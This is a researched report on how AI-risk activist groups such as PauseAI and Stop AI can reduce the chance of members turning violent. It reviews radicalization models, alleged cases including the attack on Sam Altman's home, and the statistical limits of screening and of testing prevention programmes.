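# Preventing violent radicalization in communities concerned about AI risk

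## AI risk groups and the meaning of radicalization

Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, or come close. Since about 2023, people who share that belief have organised to slow or stop the development of the most powerful systems, nearly all of them by marching, writing to politicians and arguing online. A very small number have allegedly turned to threats or attacks on AI companies and their staff. Preventing violent radicalization here means running the groups and forums where these people meet so that fewer of them turn to threats or attacks. Most of what researchers know about prevention comes from other movements, mainly jihadist and far-right ones, and one difficulty is telling how much of it applies to AI risk groups.

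### The groups

In this report, an AI risk group is an organisation or online community that campaigns or organises around catastrophic risk from AI. These groups differ considerably in their goals and methods.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. PauseAI (2024) demanded that nobody train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model of 2023, which the leading companies have long since surpassed) until its developers can guarantee its safety and keep it under democratic control. UN member states would agree to this in a treaty, and an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would approve or refuse large training runs. PauseAI campaigns for this legally, through marches, petitions, letter-writing and meetings with politicians. In *Existential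 AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, published in mid-2026, da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, counted more than fifteen national groups and about two hundred volunteer applications a month, on a total budget of under $600,000 since the founding.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership, although PauseAI lists it among its national chapters. It is run by Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training. It also wants a pause on frontier AI, and it works through media appearances, volunteer-led local groups and grassroots lobbying. It accepts people who worry about AI for almost any reason, as long as they agree with its proposed solution, as its organising director Felix De Simone explained in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

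Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after a dispute over civil disobedience, which means breaking the law openly and peacefully to make a point. Both had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use such tactics, and Elmore threw them out, as she told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Stop AI demands a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI smarter than humans at practically everything, and the destruction of all existing general-purpose models at GPT-4's level or above. Some of its other demands have little to do with extinction, such as a total ban on AI-generated images, video, audio and text. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes its methods as following those of British climate groups like Just Stop Oil. Members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested three of them for it in February 2025.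 The group promises in its proposal never to turn violent. It removed both founders in 2025, and by April 2026 five people led it jointly.

ControlAI does not organise demonstrations. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, it began in 2023 as an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, and it lobbies lawmakers and advertises. It once hired a blimp to fly over an international AI summit. It wants governments to keep companies from building superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans, and it has persuaded a number of British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on extinction risk.

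LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are discussion sites with no demands of their own. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a site about clear reasoning, and much of the argument that AI could cause human extinction took shape there. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many users of both sites work on AI safety at companies, universities and think tanks, and a fair number doubt that a mass movement would help. Da Rui and Fournes wrote their LessWrong post largely to persuade them that it would.

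Worry about AI now reaches far beyond these circles. Polls cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (April 2026) found that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future impact, though mostly because of more immediate concerns than extinction, such as automation at work and damage to human relationships. PauseAI US says 70% of Americans want a pause, but it is a campaign group. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI's British chapter within days in September 2026, after a burst of news stories about extinction warnings. The partners of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, held that October, included a nurses' union, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Women's March. Motives also vary within the AI risk groups. A founding director of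 PauseAI Australia, commenting under da Rui and Fournes's post, guessed that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI.

### Open spaces and vetted ones

"Member" means very different things across these groups. PauseAI's Discord server is a set of public chat rooms that anyone can enter, and an older page of PauseAI's website gave it over 1,500 users. The man police arrested for the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive had an account there but no role in the organisation, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). PauseAI says that its onboarding team contacts new volunteers, invites each to a one-to-one call, and steers them to a local group or a project team. Volunteers also sign an agreement. Elmore told Goldman that her group vets its volunteers and tightly controls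 its messaging. Stop AI has a public online forum as well as the small circle that plans its protests. Anyone can read LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and nearly anyone can register, often under a pseudonym. ControlAI mostly has an audience. It advertises a newsletter with more than 200,000 readers, who don't need to interact with each other.

These arrangements limit what a group can know about a person and what it can do. The moderators of a public server see a username and some messages, and can do little more than warn or ban the person behind them. An organiser who has had a call with a volunteer and sees them every second week knows their name and face, and would notice if they stopped coming or started talking differently. So when journalists ask after an attack whether the suspect "belonged" to a group, there is often no useful yes-or-no answer.

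Vetting has drawbacks, though. It keeps out isolated people who might have gained most from company, and it does not scale. Even before the September surge, Da Rui and Fournes admitted that newcomers were arriving faster than PauseAI could take them in. Giving 20,000 new sign-ups a half-hour call each would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time for a year. Most people who join an AI risk group in a busy month will therefore first meet it through its open spaces, even if its organisers would prefer otherwise.

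### Radical beliefs and radical acts

Officials and scholars began to use the word *radicalization* widely after the attacks of 11 September 2001, hoping to identify future attackers before they acted. Several early models described radicalization as a series of steps. Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism" (2005) runs from a sense of injustice through anger and moral justification to joining a terrorist group. In 2007, analysts at the New York Police Department proposed four stages, from an ordinary life to planning an attack. Both models treat the change from approving of violence to committing it as just another step. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) considers this the central mistake and replaces the single sequence with two separate pyramids, each wide at the bottom and narrow at the top.

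| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feels a personal moral duty to take up violence for the cause | Breaks the law and targets civilians ("terrorists") |
| Third | Thinks violence for the cause is justified ("justifiers") | Breaks the law for the cause ("radicals") |
| Second | Believes in the cause but does not justify violence ("sympathizers") | Takes legal political action ("activists") |
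| Base | Does not care about the cause ("neutral") | Does nothing for it ("inert") |

Everyone has a position in each pyramid, and the two can differ. People can also skip levels, whether moving up or down. Opinion radicalization is movement up the first pyramid, toward more extreme beliefs and eventually the belief that violence is justified. Action radicalization here means movement toward carrying out or helping with violence, which is narrower than movement up the second pyramid. McCauley and Moskalenko put all lawbreaking short of attacks on civilians on one level, so a protester who sits down in OpenAI's doorway and an arsonist who burns an empty warehouse are both "radicals". That level is too broad for AI risk groups, because Stop AI built itself around the first kind of act and has renounced the second.

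Two invented people show how someone can be high on one pyramid and low on the other. Ruth is 41, has read about AI for six years and expects everyone to be dead within ten. Late one night she writes that anyone who sabotaged the labs would be doing right, and she half thinks she should do it herself. That puts her close to the top of the opinion pyramid. But she has a daughter and a job, she knows nobody who would help, and her friends would be appalled. By morning she is mostly tired, and all she does is sign a petition. Owen is 22 and has read one article. After he lost his job and moved to a new city, a friend took him to a meeting. He likes the people there but can't explain what frightens them. When the friend falls out with the organisers and leaves with three others, Owen goes along. He keeps watch while they paint slogans on a wall, and the next time he drives. Then he agrees to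 something worse, because the last outing went fine and he doesn't want to let his friend down.

Most of what happens to Owen fits mechanisms that McCauley and Moskalenko name. "Unfreezing" is the loss of social ties that opens a person to new people and ideas. "Love" is joining for the sake of someone already involved, and the "slippery slope" is a series of acts, each slightly more serious than the last. The rest comes from quarrels that split the group and the isolation of the splinter afterwards. None of these needs much ideology. Ruth is the more common case. Attitudes generally predict behaviour poorly, and extreme attitudes predict extreme behaviour even less well, because norms, habits and lack of opportunity can keep people from acting on their views. A moderator who looks for alarming opinions will therefore notice Ruth but miss Owen.

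McCauley and Moskalenko estimate from rough counts that 99% of people with radical ideas never act. Around 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain told pollsters that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country, against perhaps hundreds who acted. Nobody followed those 50,000 over time, and the figure might be quite different for another cause. But it would have to be wrong by a very large factor before opinion became a useful way to identify attackers. *QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021) describes the same gap in a different movement, comparing polls that show millions of Americans believe the QAnon conspiracy theory with the relatively small threat of violence from them.

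Questionnaires also support the split, since willingness to act legally and willingness to act illegally or violently emerge as two distinct dimensions, though stated intentions are only a proxy for behavior. A 2013 study by Suedfeld, Cross and Logan fits less neatly. It compared the websites of fifteen extremist groups and found little difference between law-abiding and lawbreaking ones, but the terrorist groups' texts showed a stronger power motive and simpler thinking. Although the sample is small, a group's language may give some indication of what it does.

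Lone attackers are the main difficulty for the model, as McCauley and Moskalenko acknowledge. They write that most lone attackers have grievances and troubles like those of school shooters. A rarer type, the "caring-compelled", is socially connected and even idealistic, and acts out of unusual sympathy for victims. Their example is Clayton Waagner, an anti-abortion extremist who decided to act while holding his stillborn granddaughter. In such people a radical opinion may lead fairly directly to a radical act. This matters for AI risk because someone who sincerely expects eight billion deaths has reason to feel great sympathy for the victims. The type appears to be rare, but nobody knows whether it is as rare among people who fear extinction as it was in the movements McCauley and Moskalenko studied.

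Opinion can still do harm even though the model separates it from action. If forty people applaud Ruth's post, Owen's friend may conclude that the community would admire someone who acted violently. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) calls for more attention to how people perceive wider public opinion, since that perception can encourage or discourage violence.

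### Three levels of prevention

Governments and charities use the term countering violent extremism (CVE) for police and non-police efforts to stop people from taking up political violence or to help them leave it. Practitioners usually divide this work into three levels, borrowed from public health. Primary prevention addresses everyone in a community, secondary prevention is for people who show signs of being at risk, and tertiary prevention is for people already involved in violence or in a violent group.

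Countering violent extremism (CVE) has a poor reputation among some of the people it was meant to help. In 2015, American Muslim groups opposed an FBI website meant to help teachers and students identify people drawn to extremism, and the FBI delayed it. The two pyramids help explain the poor reputation. That same year, the US Department of Homeland Security defined violent extremists as people who "support or commit" ideologically motivated violence. This definition groups the many who approve of violence with the few who commit it, and McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that it makes the enemy a hundred times larger. They proposed renaming the field "countering extremist violence". *ABC Model*, McCauley's later commentary on another model of radicalization, goes further and suggests that efforts to turn people away from violent action may work better if they stop trying to change people's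 opinions.

An AI risk group can do all of primary prevention, arguably better than anyone else. Its organisers decide what new members hear about violence, what moderators allow, whom the group praises and what activities it offers. Governments have almost no influence over these decisions.

At the secondary level, a volunteer group can do part of the job. Its members can notice that someone has changed, talk to them, and pass the case to people with training. Under PauseAI's safeguarding protocol, for example, moderators must escalate concerns to a named contact person, witnesses should write down what they saw without investigating, and responses range from an informal chat to a ban or a referral to the authorities. PauseAI wrote the protocol mainly to protect participants, especially minors, from harassment and abuse. The same procedures would also work for a member who frightens others,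 but volunteers cannot judge how dangerous that member is and should not try to.

Tertiary prevention, which means helping someone leave a violent group or live an ordinary life after prison, is beyond what a volunteer group can do. It takes psychologists, social workers, legal powers and often police protection, over years. The most a volunteer group can usefully contribute is a former friend whom the person can still call.

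### The question

Suppose the members of two communities fear AI equally and for the same reasons. Which features of one community make it less likely than the other that a member will attack someone, threaten to, or help a person who does? Because concern about AI is the same in both, reducing it cannot be the answer. There are also practical reasons not to target it. So many people share the fear that it cannot identify the few who might act on it, and a group that treated its members' fear as a symptom would soon lose their trust. Whether AI could kill everyone is a separate question, and the answer would not change which way of moderating a chat server works better.

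Not everyone accepts this framing. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has followed these groups for years, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalize young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. On that view, the message itself is one of the features to examine. But a community can change its message without changing its beliefs. People who expect the same catastrophe can describe it as a reason for despair or as a problem they can still work on. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, took a middle position in The Philadelphia Inquirer. He said it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attacks, but that arguments about such high stakes can be misread as a justification for extreme action, and that preventing this has to be "an active, ongoing effort".

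## What happened in the known cases

Stop AI and PauseAI have each had someone who took part in their meetings or chat rooms and then allegedly turned to violence. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, disappeared in November 2025, and his colleagues then warned police and AI companies that he might be dangerous. Five months later Daniel Moreno-Gama, who had an account on PauseAI's public server, allegedly attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on what Kirchner's colleagues say he did. The killings linked to a group called the Zizians and the shots fired at a councilman's home in Indianapolis are less directly relevant.

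### Sam Kirchner and Stop AI

Kirchner, who was 27, had moved to San Francisco from Seattle. He publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and his friends say they believed him. They also describe him as hot-headed and dogmatic, and as worn down by his belief that smarter-than-human AI was imminent and would almost certainly end all human life. He often talked about the chance that it would kill his sister. One fellow activist, who had protested against nuclear weapons as a young woman and sunk into depression when nobody listened, sometimes told him to tone things down and take a breath. An adviser to the group wrote afterwards that there had been friction with Kirchner, but that they had never expected him to go this far and felt responsible for missing it.

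By autumn 2025 Kirchner was also losing control of Stop AI. On 28 October the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who had joined only that year. Hall and some other members disliked Kirchner's gloomy messaging, and Hall thinks this made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared".

At a meeting on Sunday 16 November to plan a demonstration, Kirchner argued with the others about the wording of some of its messages. According to Hall and Wynd Kaufmyn, another core organiser, he got so upset that the meeting fell apart, and he left saying he would go ahead with his idea alone. That evening, Hall says, Kirchner confronted him and demanded access to Stop AI's money. Hall refused because Kirchner's manner made him worry about what the money would be for, and Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn went with Hall to the hospital, where staff checked him for a concussion.

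By Hall's account, Kirchner was apologetic but torn on Monday, exasperated by the movement's slow progress and no longer convinced that nonviolence was working. Hall believes Kirchner's exact words were "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Members of Stop AI called the San Francisco police that day to say they were worried about what he might do, but the call had no result. Over the next few days the group dealt with the matter privately and expelled Kirchner over the alleged assault. The organisers thought the situation was manageable.

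They stopped thinking so when he failed to appear at a court hearing about his February arrest for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office. Members went to his apartment and found it unlocked and empty. He had taken his bicycle but left his laptop and phone. They called the police again, and this time they also told several AI companies that he was missing and might be dangerous. Just before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices and told employees it had information that he had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Goldman reported that people who called the police that day said he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people".

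The warnings range from "might be dangerous" to "physical harm" to "murder people", and all of them are second-hand. The account of the days before is also weakly sourced, because most of it comes from Hall, who had just replaced Kirchner as the group's leading figure and who says Kirchner hit him. Kaufmyn confirms what happened at the meeting but did not see the alleged assault. Hall's emergency room discharge form supports his claim that he went there but doesn't establish who hit him. Kirchner has not given his side. Still, Hall and Kaufmyn had little to gain by inventing any of this, because telling police and journalists that a founder of their own nonviolent group had given up on nonviolence was about the most damaging thing they could say about the group.

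Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Goldman. In the first weeks Kaufmyn thought he was probably camping somewhere. Nobody has shown what he intended, so it is hard to judge Stop AI's response by its result. The episode may have been an attack that a quick warning prevented, or a false alarm about an exhausted man who wanted to be left alone. Given what the organisers knew by the end of that week, warning the companies looks right, since one of their colleagues had allegedly used violence, had renounced nonviolence, and had vanished. But the warning had a downside for Kirchner. If he had simply gone camping, he could learn that the news had named him as a possible murderer, which might well discourage him from coming home.

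Many people in the wider AI safety community disavowed violence within days, and PauseAI disavowed Kirchner by name. PauseAI's rules count property damage as violence and forbid volunteers from doing anything illegal or disruptive, including trespassing or chaining themselves to doors. Hall said Stop AI would put more weight on the possibility of a good future and less on scaring people. He also proposed a global general strike before AI takes so many jobs that striking is no longer effective.

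Kaufmyn went to jail in August 2026 for locking OpenAI's doors during a protest. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, although the San Francisco jail had booked Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly breaking a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI. Her case is a reason to doubt that breaking the law for a cause leads naturally to hurting people for it. She and Kirchner belonged to the same small group, which had a tradition of sit-ins and blockades. When he allegedly turned to violence, she took the injured man to hospital and spoke openly about it.

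### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages in that time. PauseAI said he attended no events and took part in no campaigns. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that he never got any further in onboarding, and that her organisation uses separate channels.

On 3 December 2025, twelve days after the OpenAI lockdown, he posted, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The line looks sinister after his arrest for attempted murder, but it would have been an ordinary thing to post on a server full of people trying to recruit each other for marches and letter-writing. PauseAI said that none of his 34 messages contained an explicit call to violence. Its moderators flagged one as ambiguous and gave him a warning, but PauseAI did not say whether it was this one.

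He also posted on Stop AI's public forum several months before the attack. According to a Stop AI post quoted by Goldman, he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting there. He may have wanted to argue about political violence, find out whether the group was serious about its rules, or find like-minded people. The exchange was too short to show which. The answer ended the conversation before anyone asked why he wanted to know, whatever the merits of a flat ban on such talk.

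He began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, his lawyer later told a judge, according to Courthouse News. On 6 April he checked into a hotel in San Francisco.

At about four in the morning on 10 April, prosecutors say, he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, setting an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly tried to smash the glass doors with a chair, and police arrested him there. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege he told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside, and that he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports, citing court documents, that he had written about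 AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". If prosecutors prove their account, this is the clearest case so far of someone who feared extinction from AI attacking a person who builds it.

PauseAI banned the attempted murder suspect once news of the attack came out. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as was standard when the group banned someone, but stopped after colleagues realised that investigators might need them. Deleting messages makes sense for spammers, but in this case it could have destroyed evidence about the suspect's state of mind, and it would have looked like a cover-up even though nobody meant it as one. PauseAI disclosed the mistake itself. Any group with a similar routine could copy the messages before removing them, which takes almost no effort.

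In the same statement, PauseAI argued that organised, peaceful movements keep frightened people from turning to violence, and that without them isolated individuals would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Moreno-Gama's case is awkward for this argument because he had an account on PauseAI's server for two years but, according to PauseAI, remained almost a stranger to the movement. The volunteers who might have steadied him were in local groups and project teams he never joined. Membership of an open chat server is evidently a weak form of belonging, but his case doesn't refute PauseAI's argument, since the people whom its local groups did steady would never make the news.

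Stop AI restated its commitment to nonviolence on 14 April. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, told Goldman that some members were worried that people would associate them with the attack. She thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising would "give people something other than violence to do". The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, noted in May that many organisations critical of AI had distanced themselves from violence as a form of protest.

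Prosecutors and the defence agree on where he was but disagree about how serious his actions were. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, and described the act as an attempt on Altman's life (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026). Federal prosecutors have separately charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm. After his first court appearance, his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the matter "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026). She says he was in an acute mental health crisis. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, and Ward told reporters that he was a kind, hard-working person who had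 publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI (Associated Press, 2026).

It is also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes records, obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, which suggest that police were trying to identify a young woman who phoned his hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. He spent that night in Redding, in far northern California, and came back the next day. The authorities have not explained the trip. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since an innocent person could have made it. But a helper would change the character of the case, because someone else would have known him well enough to have noticed something.

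In June, Moreno-Gama's lawyers were seeking mental health diversion in the state case, which would pause the prosecution while he received treatment. By the 8 July hearing they had put this aside for the time being, although the court heard that he has a qualifying diagnosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco reported that Moreno-Gama had asked for the extra time. He was in custody, with the state and federal cases pending.

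### The Zizians

Outsiders use the name "Zizians" for a loose circle around Jack LaSota, a blogger who wrote as Ziz. LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s and joined the community around LessWrong, where people constantly discussed extinction from AI. LaSota and the community later fell out. In November 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others for blocking the entrance to a retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that taught reasoning skills and had close ties to AI safety researchers. Members of the LessWrong community later published warnings about the group.

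The deaths began in November 2022, when a fight between a landlord in Vallejo, California, and tenants from the group left one tenant dead and the landlord badly wounded. In January 2025 someone killed the landlord, who was due to testify against his former tenants. Three days later a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont. Prosecutors have charged people with ties to the group over both killings. Investigators have also looked into the group's connection to the fatal shooting of a couple in Pennsylvania, the parents of one of LaSota's associates.

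HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* names the Zizians in a discussion of anti-technology extremism, alongside threats against data centers and attacks on public figures such as Altman. The connection has some basis. The members met partly through a community that expected AI to decide the fate of the world, and people who believe that may come to think ordinary rules don't apply to them. But the group had many other preoccupations, including strict veganism and an unusual theory of how minds work, and it regarded some of the best-known AI safety organisations as enemies. None of the victims, a landlord, a border agent and an elderly couple, had anything to do with building AI. A housing dispute and the prospect of testimony explain the landlord's death better than any belief about superintelligence does.

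Fear of AI probably helped bring these people together, but it probably had little to do with whom they allegedly killed. Counting the killings as anti-AI violence gives a much higher death toll than the evidence supports. The case still matters to AI risk groups because the circle broke away from a community that knew some of its members well, then grew smaller and more hostile to that community. This would be just as relevant if its members had cared only about animals.

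### Indianapolis and the wider record

In the same month as the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman, apparently over a data center. Data centers are the part of the AI industry that neighbours can find most easily, but people object to them for reasons that an AI risk group might never mention. The Soufan Center found that commentary against AI often focuses on electricity rates, environmental damage, lost jobs, wealth flowing to a few dozen people, and local officials who don't seem to care. People with these grievances may never have heard of PauseAI, and nothing PauseAI does with its chat server would reach them.

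The number of cases of "anti-AI violence" depends on what is counted. Riley McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines the record of anti-AI violence so far and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. People who run AI risk groups need a finer breakdown. Only one of the four episodes here, Moreno-Gama's, is an attack on an AI company or its staff by someone who feared extinction, and it is still an allegation. Including threats adds Kirchner, including every grievance about AI adds Indianapolis, and including anyone who ever moved in AI safety circles adds the Zizians and several deaths. AI risk groups can do most about cases that fit the strictest definition, though the wider counts may matter more to the police.

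### Comparing the cases

| Case | Tie to an AI risk group | What others saw beforehand | Response before any attack | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner | Co-founder of Stop AI | Strain, quarrels, an alleged assault, a statement that nonviolence was over for him | Expulsion, two rounds of calls to police, a warning to AI companies | Missing as of April 2026; no known attack |
| Moreno-Gama | Account on PauseAI's open server; brief visit to Stop AI's forum | One ambiguous message, one question about violent talk | One warning, one firm answer | Pleaded not guilty; state and federal cases pending in July 2026 |
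| Zizians | None as a group; members came from circles around LessWrong | A blockade and arrests in 2019, then years of open hostility | Published warnings | Criminal charges over two killings |
| Indianapolis | None known | Nothing known | None known | Apparent dispute over a data center |

Kirchner's colleagues saw him all the time, and when he went missing they had an apartment to check. PauseAI's moderators had only 34 messages spread over two years, and Stop AI's forum had even less. If the two groups had shared what they had in January 2026 and realised they were dealing with the same person, they would have had an ambiguous post and an unsettling question from someone in another state who had since gone quiet. That would have been a good reason to send him a friendly message. A police department would probably not have done much with it, since the San Francisco police had taken no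 visible action on a report from people who knew Kirchner personally, the day after an alleged assault.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that the warning signs "were there all along", and gave the OpenAI lockdown as an example. The lockdown was a fair warning that somebody in these circles might turn violent, and groups that took it seriously had five months to prepare. But it gave no warning about Moreno-Gama in particular, who had been posting on a different group's server.

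Neither man's public record of peaceful advocacy was very informative. Kirchner had repeatedly professed nonviolence, and Moreno-Gama's lawyer says his client had, in effect, done the same. If both descriptions are accurate, a moderator searching for people who praised violence would not have flagged either man until very late. The statement that did alarm people was one Kirchner made privately to a colleague he had allegedly just hit.

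PauseAI and Stop AI both seem to have followed their own rules. PauseAI gave a warning for a borderline message, and Stop AI's forum answered a clear question clearly. Stop AI also expelled a founder within days of an alleged assault, a step many small groups would have found too painful. But the rules mostly covered conduct inside the group, and in each case the worry was what someone would do outside it. Once Kirchner was out and Moreno-Gama had gone silent, neither was breaking any rule that a moderator could enforce.

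### What so few cases can support

The two main cases do not show whether a group's tactics make violence more likely, because people were not assigned to the groups at random. Stop AI blocks doors, and one of its founders, Kirchner, allegedly turned violent. PauseAI forbids lawbreaking, and the suspect linked to it was barely known to the group. But Kirchner split from PauseAI because he wanted to do things it would not allow, so he may always have been more likely than its other volunteers to lose patience. It is equally possible that being thrown out of a large, cautious group, then outvoted in and expelled from a small, confrontational one, left him with fewer and fewer people who could talk him down.

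Moreno-Gama's messages pose a related problem. People know about them because of the attack. Nobody has published the messages of the other people on that server who wrote that it was time to act, and it's a safe guess that nearly all of them did no more than attend a protest. After an attack, it is easy to find a remark that seems to have been a warning. To judge whether such remarks predict violence, researchers would need to know how often people make them and never become violent.

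There are also too few cases to estimate a rate, let alone a trend. Suppose there was exactly one attack by someone who feared extinction from AI between PauseAI's founding in May 2023 and December 2026, and that such attacks happen at random with a steady average frequency. The standard 95% interval for a Poisson count of one would then put the expected number of attacks over that period between about 0.03 and 5.6, or anywhere from one attack every 140 years to three every two years. With three attacks instead of one, the top of the range would still be fourteen times the bottom. The assumption of a steady frequency is also doubtful, since the number of people worried about AI grew enormously in 2026. HSToday cites the researcher Mauro Lubrano as seeing a steady escalation of anti-technology violence that is likely to get significantly worse. He may be right, and he is drawing on a much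 broader category of violence, but there are too few cases from AI risk groups to confirm it.

A few cases can refute the claim that something never happens. Before November 2025, an organiser could have believed that a colleague who sincerely and publicly committed to nonviolence would not become dangerous, or that deleting a banned user's messages was harmless. One example is enough to show that these assumptions are unsafe, but far more evidence is needed to show which rule or habit would have made an attack less likely. PauseAI's moderators could provide one of the most useful figures, the number of other people they have warned over an ambiguous message, and report what became of those people.

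## What prevention research can measure

Political violence is rare, so researchers who study how to prevent it have very few cases to examine. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) reports 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019, compared with about 1.2 million violent crimes of all kinds. At that rate, if researchers followed 10,000 randomly chosen Americans for their whole lives, probably none of them would commit political violence.

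Most studies therefore measure a proxy, an outcome that stands in for violence and happens often enough to count. Moderation studies tend to count hateful posts, and evaluations of particular programmes often record participants' attitudes. A proxy is useful for prevention only if reducing it also reduces violence, and researchers can rarely check that. For example, if the forum used by Ruth, the invented member with the late-night post about sabotage, started banning people for such posts, the number of posts would probably fall within days. But Ruth might still feel the same, and her friends would have lost a chance to notice.

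### Searching a large community for attackers

Suppose a chat server has 20,000 members, two of whom would attack someone if nobody intervened. The moderators have a remarkably good screening tool that flags 90% of future attackers and only 1% of everyone else. On average, it would flag about 202 members, about 200 of whom would never have attacked anyone.

| | Would attack | Would not attack | Total |
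|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 | 19,998 × 0.01 = 200 | 201.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 19,798 | 19,798.2 |
| Total | 2 | 19,998 | 20,000 |

If a tool screens 20,000 people, two of whom are attackers, and flags 90% of attackers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag about 202 people. On average, 1.8 of them will be attackers, or 0.9%. Almost all the flags are wrong because the 1% error rate applies to 19,998 people and only two are attackers.

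Nobody knows how common future attackers are (the base rate), and it could be higher than two in 20,000. PauseAI's server, for example, had one alleged attacker among some 1,500 users, though that figure overstates the risk because it comes from the one server that made the news. Even at one attacker per 1,500 members, about 17 of every 18 people the tool flagged would be harmless. Cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would help more. In the original example, one flagged person in 12 would then be an attacker.

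Whether these odds are acceptable depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. If a volunteer sends each of them a friendly message, 200 messages take a few evenings and a mistake does little harm. If the group bans all 200 or reports them to the police, it wrongs about 200 people to find two, and some of the 200 may lose the only friends who share their worries.

The base-rate problem is much smaller when a group starts from one person's behaviour instead of scanning thousands of accounts. Stop AI's organisers did this with Sam Kirchner, who had allegedly punched a colleague, said that nonviolence was over for him, and vanished. Very few harmless people do all of that in one week, so the evidence could outweigh even a very low base rate.

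### Testing whether a programme works

The same rarity makes it nearly impossible to test prevention directly. Imagine that one person in 10,000 in some population would commit an attack, and that a programme cuts this to one in 20,000. A trial assigns people at random to receive the programme or not. By convention, it should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power) and only a 5% chance of a false positive when the programme does nothing (its significance level). The standard formula for the number of people in each arm is

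n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values for 5% significance and 80% power, p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00005. The first term is 7.84. The bracket is almost exactly 0.00015, and the squared difference is 0.0000000025, so the second part comes to 60,000. Multiplying gives about 470,000 people in each arm, or 940,000 altogether.

There would be about 47 attackers in the arm without the programme and 24 in the arm with it, so the researchers would have to observe roughly 70 attacks. So far, there is one alleged attack on record by someone who feared extinction from AI.

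A smaller trial could easily give a misleading result. If researchers gave the programme to half of the 20,000-member server and it halved the risk, the expected number of attackers would be 0.5 in that half and one in the other. If attacks are independent random events, there is about a 53% chance that the half with the programme would still have at least as many attackers as the half without it. Members also talk to each other, so the programme's effects would spread to the other half. Researchers would have to randomise whole communities instead, and there are only a few AI risk groups.

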